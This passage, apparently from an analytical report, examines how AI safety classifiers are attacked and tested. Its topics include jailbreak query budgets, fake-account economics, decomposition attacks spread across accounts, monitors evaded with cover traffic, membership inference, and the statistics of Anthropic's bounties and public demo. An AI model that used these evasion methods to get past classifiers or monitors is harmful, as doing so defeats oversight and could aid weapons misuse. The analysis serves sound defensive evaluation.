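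If the detector adds new noise to each answer, the noise can also reveal where the boundary is. An attacker who submits the same input several times and gets different answers knows that the input is close to the boundary, much as she would if the detector had declined to answer.

*CREDIT* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment of fresh noise, because averaging it out uses up queries. An attacker limited to 10,000 queries who submits every input ten times can test only 1,000 different inputs, and reduces the noise only about threefold. In *CREDIT*'s experiment, repeating queries this way produced a worse copy of the model. This is reassuring about attackers who want to copy a whole detector, but less so about an attacker who wants to get one particular message through, because she needs to repeat queries more than vary them.

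### What answers reveal about the training data

A detector often gives more confident scores to examples from its training data, so its answers can reveal whether a particular conversation was in that data. A detector for users in distress, for example, may be trained on real conversations about self-harm or mental illness.

Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, tested whether an attacker can find out which conversations a detector was trained on. They used detectors they had trained themselves from four open language models. The attacker submits candidate conversations to a company's detector and compares its confidence on each one with that of a reference detector trained on similar but separate data. If the company's detector is much more confident, the conversation was probably in its training data.

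Earlier attackers usually applied this test to all the candidates. Hughes and colleagues used a third detector to pick out ambiguous conversations and concentrated on those. Any detector can be confident about an obvious case, but confidence about a difficult one suggests that it has memorised the answer. On a detector for users who might need emotional support, this attack identified 19% of the conversations labelled as showing distress, at a false-positive rate of 5%, which was 3.5 times as many as the best existing method found on its own.

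The 19% figure is more alarming when a larger share of the candidate conversations came from the training data. If half of 1,000 candidates did, the attacker would correctly identify 95 and wrongly pick out 25. If only 1% of 10,000 did, she would identify 19 and wrongly pick out 495, so she could be confident about hardly any of them. She also needs the text of each conversation beforehand, so the attack would suit someone who has seen a person's messages, perhaps an abusive partner or an employer, and wants to know whether the company labelled those messages as a sign of distress.

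An attacker can easily find a reference detector, because several companies let anyone download theirs. The attacker also needs confidence scores, which visitors to a chatbot demo seldom get. Hiding the scores makes the attack harder but may not prevent it, since Hughes and colleagues cite an earlier attack on other classifiers that used only their verdicts.

The researchers also considered defences. Removing unusual conversations from the training data looked unpromising, because the vulnerable conversations didn't stand out. Adding a little noise to the detector's scores lowered the attack's AUROC (here, a measure of how well it tells training conversations from others) by 2 to 5 percentage points and reduced the detector's accuracy by less than one point. If the detector adds new noise to each answer, though, an attacker could weaken this defence by submitting the same conversation many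 times.

How a company prepares its training data also affects how much an attacker can learn. Companies sometimes repeat rare examples so that a detector learns from them properly. When Hughes and colleagues did this, the attack's AUROC on ambiguous conversations rose to as much as 0.955. Adding paraphrases instead made the attack less successful and improved the detector. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers carry less of this risk because they were trained on examples written by a language model. A company that trains a distress detector on its users' own conversations takes a much greater risk by letting strangers see its scores.

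## What rate limits, account rules and API access change

An attacker learns very little from a plain block, but these small amounts add up over hundreds of thousands of queries. Owners therefore try to limit how many queries anyone can make. They can cap the queries from each account, charge for each query, or ban accounts that set off the detector too often. They can also use batch-level monitoring to look for suspicious patterns across many queries instead of judging each one alone.

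| Control | What it limits | Honest people it burdens |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per account | How fast one account can send queries | Developers, testers and other heavy users, and people who share an internet address if the company counts by address |
| Price per query | How many queries an attacker can afford | Students, amateurs and researchers without funding |
| Bans after repeated flags | How many blocked queries one account can make | People whose work resembles an attack, such as chemists and security staff |
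| Batch-level monitoring | Repetitive or coordinated queries, even when each looks harmless | People who run large tests, and anyone who objects to a company comparing their queries with strangers' |

Caps and bans apply to each account separately, so an attacker can get more queries by using more accounts. If the company charges per query, spreading the same number of queries across accounts doesn't reduce what she pays. Batch-level monitoring can treat several accounts as one if the company can tell that they belong together.

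### The arithmetic of 660,000 queries

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had beaten a leading safety classifier using only its block-or-pass answers. The search took about 660,000 queries, cost about $330, and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

With a cap of 1,000 queries a day, one account would need 660 days to make 660,000 queries, while a hundred accounts would need less than a week. Making *N* queries takes *N*/(*ac*) days with *a* accounts and a daily cap of *c* on each, so an attacker can offset a cap ten times as strict by using ten times as many accounts. A cap therefore slows attackers only to the extent that extra accounts are hard to get.

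Extra accounts don't remove every delay. If each query depends on the previous answer and each answer takes a second, 660,000 queries take more than a week, however many accounts the attacker has.

The queries in the institute's search cost about a twentieth of a cent each. At one cent each, the whole search would have cost $6,600, and at ten cents, $66,000. A customer who sends 20 messages a day would pay about $6 a month at one cent per message and $60 at ten cents. A price that would trouble a well-funded attacker would probably drive away many ordinary customers first. Charging for blocked queries, as Anthropic does in some categories, puts more of the cost on attackers.

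The $330 covers only the queries. UK AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The institute notes that the classifier's designers meant it to stop less skilled attackers, who would probably have smaller query budgets and struggle with the details. But attackers would no longer need that expertise if somebody shared a working tool. To make this less likely, the institute withheld its code and part of the method.

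### How hard accounts are to multiply

Many websites ask new users to enter a code sent by text message. Sellers offer phone numbers that can receive these codes, and their prices roughly indicate what a fake account costs. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. At the American price, verifying a hundred accounts costs $26.

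These averages cover online platforms in general, so the price of a fake account on an AI service could be quite different. Some purchases also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. They attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification, which suggests that identity rules make fake accounts more expensive.

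AI companies have already faced networks much larger than a hundred accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese competitors of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The accounts exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude. The competitors allegedly bought access from proxy services, which resell it through their own accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, enough to make 660,000 queries with only 33 from each account.

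Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi chatbot, passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account sent about six requests a day, fewer than many honest customers send, so no reasonable cap on requests per account would have stopped it. At that pace, the same accounts could make 660,000 queries in about three weeks.

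Alibaba allegedly made nearly 3 million exchanges on its busiest day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

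### What bans add, and whom they catch

A request sent for distillation often looks harmless by itself, so an account can send many before anyone notices. Someone searching for a jailbreak sets off the detector repeatedly, so bans are a more serious obstacle to jailbreaking than to distillation. UK AISI acknowledges that repeated flags on ordinary accounts would probably have led to bans.

In the earlier example, accounts cost $20 each and are banned after 50 blocked queries. If the detector blocked half of the 660,000 queries, the attacker would use up 6,600 accounts, which would cost $132,000, or 400 times as much as the queries themselves. If each account required only a 26-cent phone verification, the total would be about $1,700. Bans therefore protect a paid product much better than a free one. A demo that requires no account can ban only an internet address, which an attacker can change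 by using a proxy.

Companies already ban many accounts. Anthropic closed 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. Many of these bans may have been unrelated to jailbreaks, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists other grounds, such as signing up from an unsupported country or otherwise breaching the terms of service.

The number of honest people among them is hard to estimate. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, roughly one for every 30 appeals. The low reversal rate could mean that mistakes are rare or that the company seldom changes its mind. Some people with a good case will have switched to another chatbot without appealing.

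When Anthropic detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, it can require users to verify their identity and ban those who fail. Most customers never face this check, but honest users who do must hand over personal documents because their behaviour resembled fraud.

### Looking for patterns across accounts

A detector that evaluates each query separately can't detect that someone is sending the thousandth variation of the same request. UK AISI recommends batch-level monitoring for this reason, and doubts that improving the classifier alone would be enough. Monitoring is fairly simple when all the queries come from one account, but gets harder when attackers spread them across accounts.

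*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) simulated attackers who divided hacking exercises among AI agents in separate accounts, so that no single conversation revealed the plan. An ordinary monitor read one conversation at a time. The researchers' monitor also grouped similar conversations from different accounts and had a language model examine the suspicious groups.

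When harmless conversations outnumbered attack conversations 100 to 1, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary one caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. At that rate, about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations are wrongly refused, which is a lot for a gain of 11 percentage points. Brown and colleagues also found that the new monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and the ratio on a real service is probably far higher than 100 to 1.

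Their monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. Six testers spent two months attacking it and reused variations of their jailbreaks under different user names. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related attempts accumulated. This is encouraging because anyone searching for a jailbreak has to try many similar wordings.

#### When accounts cannot be linked

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder problem for the defender. A simulated attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, asks for each part under a new identity, and combines the answers somewhere the company can't see. The researchers created 91 harmful programming tasks that an AI model refuses outright but that can be split this way, with 365 parts in all. They also produced 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts, as honest programmers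 might send.

Sun and colleagues compared ten policies, ranging from no defence to a monitor with perfect knowledge of which part each request would supply. They counted a policy as usable if it blocked at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, every usable policy let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first try and all of them by the second. The table shows the results for one try.

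| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matching harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | None |
| Best usable monitor | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Strictest practical monitor | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Perfect knowledge of what each request supplies | 0% | 25.5% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | None |

Even a monitor with perfect knowledge of the requests must refuse many honest ones, because the attacker and the honest programmer ask for the same thing. The defender can ruin a task by refusing one of its parts. Suppose that, for each of the 365 parts, one honest person makes the same request. Ruining all 91 tasks then means refusing 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 25%. Refusing half as many would stop only half of the attacks. A cleverer monitor can't improve on this, because the attacker and the programmer differ only in what they do with the answers.

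Account rules can change how many requests a defender must refuse to stop attacks. Sun and colleagues calculated this for an ideal defender facing attackers who get only one try. If honest users kept recognisable accounts, the defender could stop every attack by refusing about 0.8% of the matching requests, mostly by distrusting newcomers. If honest users were as anonymous as the attackers, the defender had to refuse 17.5%.

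Allowing retries removed most of that advantage. In one favourable set-up, a practical monitor stopped every attack on the first try, but almost 99% succeeded when attackers had a second try. In another experiment, attackers who adapted to block-or-pass answers succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for those who didn't.

These results depend on how many honest users request the same parts as the attacker, and Sun and colleagues had to construct that traffic themselves. When they made matching requests scarce, attackers succeeded against one monitor about 40% of the time on the first try and 84% after five. The tasks were also synthetic and covered only programming. Real companies may have evidence that the simulated defenders lacked, such as payment details.

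Sun and colleagues adapted Brown and colleagues' design as one of their ten policies, and it stopped nothing within the limits. The two teams used different harmless traffic, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Brown and colleagues hid attacks among ordinary coding and web conversations, where a cluster of hacking fragments stands out, while Sun and colleagues hid them among requests for exactly the same code. A jailbreak search seems closer to Brown and colleagues' conditions, in which monitoring helped, because few honest users send hundreds of variations of a forbidden question.

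#### Campaigns to copy a model

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested monitoring against attempts to copy a model. Khilar inserted simulated campaigns into real chat logs from WildChat, each using 50 accounts that were about as active as a typical user. Monitors that judged accounts separately caught almost none of them.

Three monitors that compared accounts did much better in a final test on 17 weeks of traffic that Khilar had set aside. They caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without a campaign. When the campaigns included ordinary text as cover, only one of the three caught any, and it did so in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the set-up. But campaigns that escaped every monitor improved a small student model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did.

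A 2% rate means about one false alarm a year, but a single alarm can implicate a whole group of accounts. The monitors also responded to coordinated interest in a subject, whatever the reason. When Khilar simulated an honest customer running a standard mathematics test from ten accounts, the most reliable monitor raised an alarm every week.

The campaigns made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each sample, which makes the catch rates look better than they would on a large service. A campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. When campaigns made up 2.5% or less of accounts, Khilar found no monitor that both caught them and kept false alarms low. The logs came from a public chat site, and the study used internet addresses in place of accounts. It didn't cover jailbreaks.

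Monitoring works much better when the company already knows some of the accounts involved. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method identified 96% to 100% of the total, although in this test it was also given the campaign's size. Anthropic has identified such initial accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing and internet addresses. It now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them all together, because banning them one at a time gives the organisation time to open more.

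### A web page or an API

An owner can offer a demo as a web page, where visitors type their attacks, or through an API, which lets visitors' programs send them. This choice affects how effective rate limits and account rules can be.

| | Web page | API |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Awkward, because a program has to imitate a person using a browser | Easy, because programs are the intended users |
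| Control over the input | Usually the visitor's own messages | Often the chatbot's instructions and the earlier messages too |
| Logging | Address and timing, plus an account if the demo requires one | The customer's account and requests, unless the company has agreed not to keep them |
| Identity checks | Often none, or an email address | Usually a payment method |
| Terms of use | A demo can allow attacks by hand and forbid automated ones | Ordinary terms allow automation and forbid attacks, so testers need special permission |

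A person who types one query a minute for eight hours a day makes 480 queries a day, and would need almost four years to reach 660,000. Having to type by hand can therefore limit an honest visitor even if the site sets no formal cap. A determined attacker can automate a browser, but must then avoid the site's bot checks, and the traffic may look odd to anyone who examines the logs.

An API customer can often rewrite earlier parts of a conversation before sending it. Anthropic found attackers doing this to make Claude reveal its private reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the material that comes before that reasoning. A company that lets testers use only a web page will learn little about such attacks.

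An API account's payment details and request history can point to the wrong person when the account is misused. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's API key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have been logged under that company's account. Some customers also have agreements under which Anthropic doesn't retain their requests, and Anthropic lists abuse of this arrangement among the ways state-linked researchers get around its controls.

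Anthropic says that proxy services spread their traffic across its own API and other firms' cloud platforms, so no single company sees all of it. To compensate, Anthropic shares technical clues with those firms and with rival AI companies. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes, because fraudsters often used them to get in. Honest researchers now have more to prove when they apply for the kind of access that methodical testing requires.

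### What tight limits cost a demo

Strict rate limits can hold back honest testers more than criminals, who will open extra accounts even if the rules forbid it. How much this matters depends on the kind of weakness the owner hopes to find.

Suppose a roughly random query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing a certain flaw. Testers would need about 30,000 queries in total for a 95% chance of finding it. A week-long demo with a cap of 50 queries a day allows each visitor 350, so 86 visitors could send enough. A crowd can therefore find this sort of flaw under a tight cap if enough people take part.

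Some searches can't be divided in this way, because each query builds on earlier answers. Nearly 1,900 visitors with 350 queries each could make 660,000 queries together, but if everyone starts from the beginning, no search runs longer than 350 queries. Visitors could share their results, though few people competing for a prize would want to. UK AISI completed its search on accounts exempt from bans, an exemption that companies normally give only to vetted testers.

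Brown and colleagues benefited from allowing heavy use. Their six testers made more than 100,000 attacks in two months, or about 280 each per day. The testers exposed two faults in the monitor, one that delayed the detection of related attacks and another that caused too many false positives. The researchers changed the monitor to address both. With a cap of 50 attacks per tester per day, the same number of attacks would have taken about 11 months.

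Batch-level monitoring can also hinder legitimate testing if it triggers automatic bans. A team that tests a detector systematically from several accounts looks much like the honest customer who set off Khilar's alarm every week. The owner of a demo can avoid this by asking teams to register their accounts together and running the monitor with bans turned off. The registrations would show which accounts were working together, so the owner could check how many of those groups the monitor had found.

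The owner could also start every visitor on a low cap and raise it for those who register and report their progress. An attacker could ask for the higher cap too, but she would have to share some of her findings with the owner to get it.

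## What a public trial shows about a defence

Anthropic has let both approved outsiders and the general public try to break its constitutional classifiers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in a two-month private bounty, but someone found one within a week in the public demo of February 2025. Open access may be better at exposing flaws, or the second system may have been weaker. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, because a trial of this size can easily end without a successful attack even when the defence has a serious flaw.

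### Two months with approved testers

To choose testers for the bounty, Sharma and colleagues asked applicants open-ended questions and had the language model Claude 3 Opus score the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Most of the 405 people they invited had tried jailbreaking before, and some hunted bugs full time. Only about 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

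The testers had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Anthropic explained the design of the defence to the testers and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak worked on.

The testers sent in 113 reports, and the researchers set aside 28 of them, mostly as off-topic or not applicable. No tester got answers to all ten questions in any of the remaining 85 reports, though nine reports had answers to more than six. When the researchers counted only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report had more than five, and the most successful tester had only six across all their reports.

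One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the output classifier to the chatbot. The mistake let testers read up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count the report because the classifier had worked. That is fair for measuring the classifier, but a real attacker would still have got the extra text. The result of zero universal jailbreaks therefore applies to the classifiers, and the full system that testers attacked did a little worse.

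The figure of "over 3,000 hours" is also an estimate. The researchers divided their logs into short periods and assumed that a person was working in any period with at least one query. They set the length of the periods to match the hours that 69 testers reported in a survey. This gave a best estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and Anthropic publicised the lower, more cautious end. Testers may have exaggerated their hours in the survey, which would make all three figures too high.

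### A week in public

The demo opened on 3 February 2025 with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. It offered no prizes at first, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a Twitter user who complained that the company was "having the community do your work for you with no reward". On 5 February, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

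Nobody passed every level in the first five days. According to Anthropic, four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days. One of them, the two-person team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another entrant's jailbreak borderline universal because it involved giving the model parts of the last answer and reworking the prompt for some other questions. HackerOne reports that the other two entrants used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic added prizes for the two finishers who had not won the original ones.

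| | Private bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Who could enter | Invited applicants | Anyone |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Forbidden questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| People counted | 183, with at least 15 queries and 3 blocks each | 339, who had each passed at least one question |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Feedback on detail | Verdicts on a submitted report, usually with one retry | An automated grader |
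| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Entrants who passed every question | None | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1, and 1 borderline |

Anthropic recorded 13,960 users, who made more than 800,000 chats and spent an estimated 10,000 hours or more on the demo. The table includes only the 339 who had passed at least one question, because Anthropic wanted to measure the defence against people with some jailbreaking experience. They were about 2.4% of the users but made over 300,000 of the chats. They averaged about 11 hours each, compared with roughly half an hour for everyone else.

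Counting only people who passed a question sensibly leaves out casual visitors, but it measures success as well as effort. The 3,700 hours would exclude someone who worked for 30 hours without passing the first level. The bounty's rule was better in this respect because it depended on what people had tried. Passing a level may not always have shown success either. VentureBeat reported that a bug in the interface let testers advance without a jailbreak.

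The totals are also imprecise, so any calculation of hours per jailbreak is approximate. When the first person finished, Jan Leike, who works on safety at Anthropic, announced that it had taken about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours (The Decoder, 2025). Anthropic's final account gives almost the same totals, although three more entrants had finished by then. Either very little happened in between or nobody updated the figures.

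### Grading dangerous answers by machine

Few people are qualified to judge whether an answer about nerve agents is detailed enough to be dangerous, and a company can't hire them to read thousands of submissions, so both trials used language models instead.

For the bounty, Sharma and colleagues collected answers to each question from a model without safeguards and turned them into a list of key points. Another model checked which of these points a submission covered. On a question about a toxin, for example, the list had 12 points and the answers from the model without safeguards covered 9.2 on average, so a submission had to cover five to pass.

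Testers learned to collect points without getting dangerous answers. Some reworded a question until it was practically harmless, then submitted general laboratory text that shared vocabulary with the forbidden answer. One submission scored 8 out of 12 on the toxin question with a prompt that never mentioned the toxin or its source. Others asked for extremely long answers, which covered more points. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the testers had targeted the grading, the weakest part of the system.

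The researchers have an interest in that conclusion, but a further experiment supports it. They tried a random tenth of the bounty's prompts on a model with no safety training. Only about 16% produced an answer that passed, probably because testers had distorted their questions to get past the classifiers. Ordinary safety training reduced this to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. About 84% of the prompts failed even on the model with no safety training, so the 0.5% figure does not mean that the classifiers stopped 99.5% of the attacks.

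The demo used a simpler grader. Claude compared each answer with one from an unguarded internal model and decided whether the two shared enough detail. The grader's main fault was that it sometimes refused to grade, which according to Anthropic happened with about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for question 4. Most visitors ran it again. Anthropic later calculated that a rerun would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. It also regraded the submissions of two people who had passed question 7 but not question 8, since a grading error on question 8 could have kept them from being counted as finishers.

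These errors are too small to change the main result. But we can't tell from them whether a passing answer would have helped anyone make a weapon. The demo's grader also looked for overlap with an unguarded answer, so it too may have wrongly passed answers that used the right vocabulary.

### Was the demo easier than real misuse?

Anthropic argues that the demo made its system look weaker than it would be in use. Visitors had a grader to help them, which real attackers lack, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. In a deployed product, Anthropic could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and update the classifiers if it found a flaw.

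Both points are reasonable, though the grader matters less to an attacker with enough training to judge the answers. But the demo was harder than real misuse in some ways. A criminal can take months, rather than the week visitors had. Visitors also had to get answers to eight questions the owner had picked, including whichever one the classifiers guarded best, while a criminal needs answers only to his own. A state weapons programme would have a stronger motive than a $20,000 prize. It isn't obvious which set of differences matters more.

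### What a trial without a success can rule out

If Anthropic had planned a five-day demo, it could have truthfully announced that hundreds of skilled people had attacked the system and nobody had passed all eight levels. Two more days of testing would have made that claim out of date. Anthropic had at least published the closing date in advance, whereas an owner who can end a trial at any time can choose a moment when the results look good.

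The same problem affects the bounty. Suppose universal jailbreaks turn up at random, at a steady rate of *r* per hour of attack. The chance that a trial of *T* hours finds none is then

P(none) = e^(−*rT*).

The demo produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, if the 3,000-hour private bounty had tested the same system under the same conditions, the probability of it finding no universal jailbreak would have been e^(−3,000/3,700), or about 0.44.

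The answer depends on several choices that nobody can make with confidence:

| Length of the trial | Assumed rate of universal jailbreaks | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 hours | One in 3,700 hours | 0.44 |
| 4,720 hours, the best estimate for the bounty | One in 3,700 hours | 0.28 |
| 3,000 hours | Two in 3,700 hours, counting the borderline one | 0.20 |
| 3,000 hours | One in 10,000 hours, counting every visitor's time | 0.74 |

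A rate based on a single event is also extremely uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, so the demo's true rate could be anywhere from one universal jailbreak in about 660 hours to one in about 146,000 hours.

A trial of *T* hours with no successes rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate of success above 3/*T* per hour, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. For 3,000 hours, that limit is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. A determined team of five could put in 1,000 hours in five weeks, so "no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours" can't exclude a defence that such a team would break in about that time.

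The bug bounty and the later public demo tested different systems, so their results can't be added together to get a better estimate for either. The total would be one universal jailbreak in at least 6,700 hours. The bounty tested a prototype too strict for ordinary use, while the demo tested an improved design and covered only chemical weapons. The trials also differed in their questions, testers, feedback and prizes, any of which could change how quickly people find a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* comes close to combining them when it describes a bug bounty "in which one universal jailbreak was found", as if there had been only one trial.

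For the same reason, we can't tell from the trials whether open entry works better than vetting testers. To find out, a company would have to give approved testers and the public the same classifiers, the same questions and the same grader, and compare what each group found per hour.

### Attackers who learn

The formula assumes that every hour of attack has the same chance of success, as it would if people tried random prompts and ignored the results. Attackers instead use each refusal to choose the next attempt.

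All four finishers finished in the last two days of the seven-day demo, which is consistent with attackers learning as they went. If they had been equally likely to finish on any day, the chance of this would be (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%, so a steady rate describes the week badly. Learning isn't the only possible explanation, because there was no prize money for the first two days and everyone needed time to work through eight levels.

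Total hours spent attacking a defence can be a misleading measure of how well it was tested, because attackers improve with practice. Suppose a certain jailbreak takes one person 30 hours of practice to find. A hundred people who work for 20 hours each won't find it, while 20 people who work for 100 hours each may all find it, even though both groups put in 2,000 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues report a later bounty in which testers found four jailbreaks that got half-detailed answers to all eight questions from a system with separate input and output classifiers. The testers estimated that these took 27 hours each on average. The only such jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. A visitor to a week-long demo would have to work more than 14 hours a day to match that, so a short demo can miss this kind of jailbreak however many people take part.

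Attackers also vary in skill, which makes a trial more likely to find nothing than the formula implies. The 3,000-hour trial has an average of 0.81 universal jailbreaks. Suppose half of all such trials attract a brilliant attacker and find 1.62 on average, while the other half attract no such attacker and find none. The average is still 0.81, but the chance of finding nothing rises from 0.44 to about 0.60.

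Learning can also work in the owner's favour. If attackers try their best ideas early and then run out, another month of failure is more reassuring than the formula implies. A steady rate may also describe some trials fairly well. In Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, for example, successes grew roughly in line with attempts. Totals don't show which pattern applies, but an owner could show it by publishing how long each tester worked and how far they got, without names or prompts.

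### Counting only universal jailbreaks

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, criticised Anthropic's measure on the day the demo opened. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have "demonstrated concerning gaps" in the defence.

The bounty's detailed results give him some support. Sharma and colleagues found that, at the half-detail standard, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. A universal jailbreak had to succeed on all ten, so the headline result depended heavily on the hardest questions. The same was true of the demo. Four entrants passed all eight levels and two more passed the first seven, so six would have finished without the last level.

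Sharma and colleagues reply that partial success is of little use to a novice, who needs a correct answer at every step of a long process. In their simple model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, about what their best tester achieved, and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers to all *N* steps is 0.6^*N*, or about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty.

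The researchers admit that real steps aren't independent or equally difficult. The model also favours the defence because it assumes the attacker can't complete any step without the chatbot. Someone who already knows how to do five of the ten steps needs only the other five, and the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is about 8%. A textbook, a search engine or a less guarded model could also supply some steps. However, the 60% figure overstates attackers' success, since many of the answers behind it had merely fooled the grader.

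So the reply works for long processes and novice attackers, but gets weaker as the attacker needs less help. In its own risk assessment, Anthropic rates its protection lower for threats that require only "relatively small amounts of guidance". Finding one flaw in a company's software may take only one good answer, so a count of universal jailbreaks is a poor measure of that danger.

Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic still claimed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak against its Claude Mythos model. The company had classed the jailbreak that prompted a US government response as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic defines a narrow jailbreak as one that depends on the details of a particular question or context. This definition describes how widely a jailbreak works, but not how much harm it could do where it does work.

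### Weaknesses per query

After the demo, Anthropic ran further private bounties. Anthropic says one of them tested an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release, with rewards of up to $25,000. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published results for four systems and changed the main measure to the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" per query. These were attacks that got half-detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

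This measure partly answers Willison's objection, because an attack that works on six questions now counts. It also accounts for some systems receiving far more attacks than others. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals. These assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently, but attackers learn, so the real uncertainty is larger.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
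|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system, with a linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The rates fall from top to bottom, which is encouraging, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust of the four, but all the intervals overlap. If the final system had the same weakness rate as the oldest one, there would still be about a 12% chance of testers finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. The final system also received only about 1,700 hours of testing, less than half the time the demo's counted visitors spent. Anthropic is appropriately cautious in saying that no tester has "yet" discovered a universal jailbreak against it.

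The test conditions also changed. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, paid relatively less for attacks that worked on only a few questions, and gave testers sample questions with the lists of points that the grader used. Better information and higher rewards should have helped attackers, which makes the low rates more impressive, but the new questions could have been harder. The classifiers also protected different versions of Claude, though the researchers think this made little difference to the comparison between the first two systems.

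Queries also vary in effort, from an idle first try to the result of a week's thought. Automated attacks distort the measure even more. UK AISI's search of about 660,000 queries, counted as one vulnerability, works out at 0.0015 per thousand queries, a lower rate than any in the table. An owner who looked only at the rate would rank this attack as a minor problem, although it was cheap to run. Rates per query are useful for comparing similar groups of people who type their own attacks, but they should not be compared with results from programs.

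Nobody in the bounty got full detail on all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A customer who heard only about the bounty would have thought the defence stronger than it was.

### Tests that can't fight back

Companies also test detectors without attackers, by running a fixed set of old or computer-generated jailbreaks. Before the demo, Anthropic tried 10,000 generated prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 86% succeeded without classifiers, compared with 4.4% with the improved classifiers. The prompts included some techniques left out of the training data, and no single technique worked on all ten test questions. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks,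 but visitors to the demo found one in less than a week.

A fixed test doesn't measure how often a detector fails when people rewrite blocked prompts and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found rates near zero using fixed or weak attacks.

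Replaying prompts from a human trial has the same limitation. Sharma and colleagues replayed some of the bounty's prompts against their improved classifiers and measured a lower success rate than against the prototype. They warn that this result may not be representative, because the testers had designed those prompts to beat a different system. Cunningham and colleagues caution that a company relying only on synthetic tests may end up with a detector that has only learned to pass those tests.

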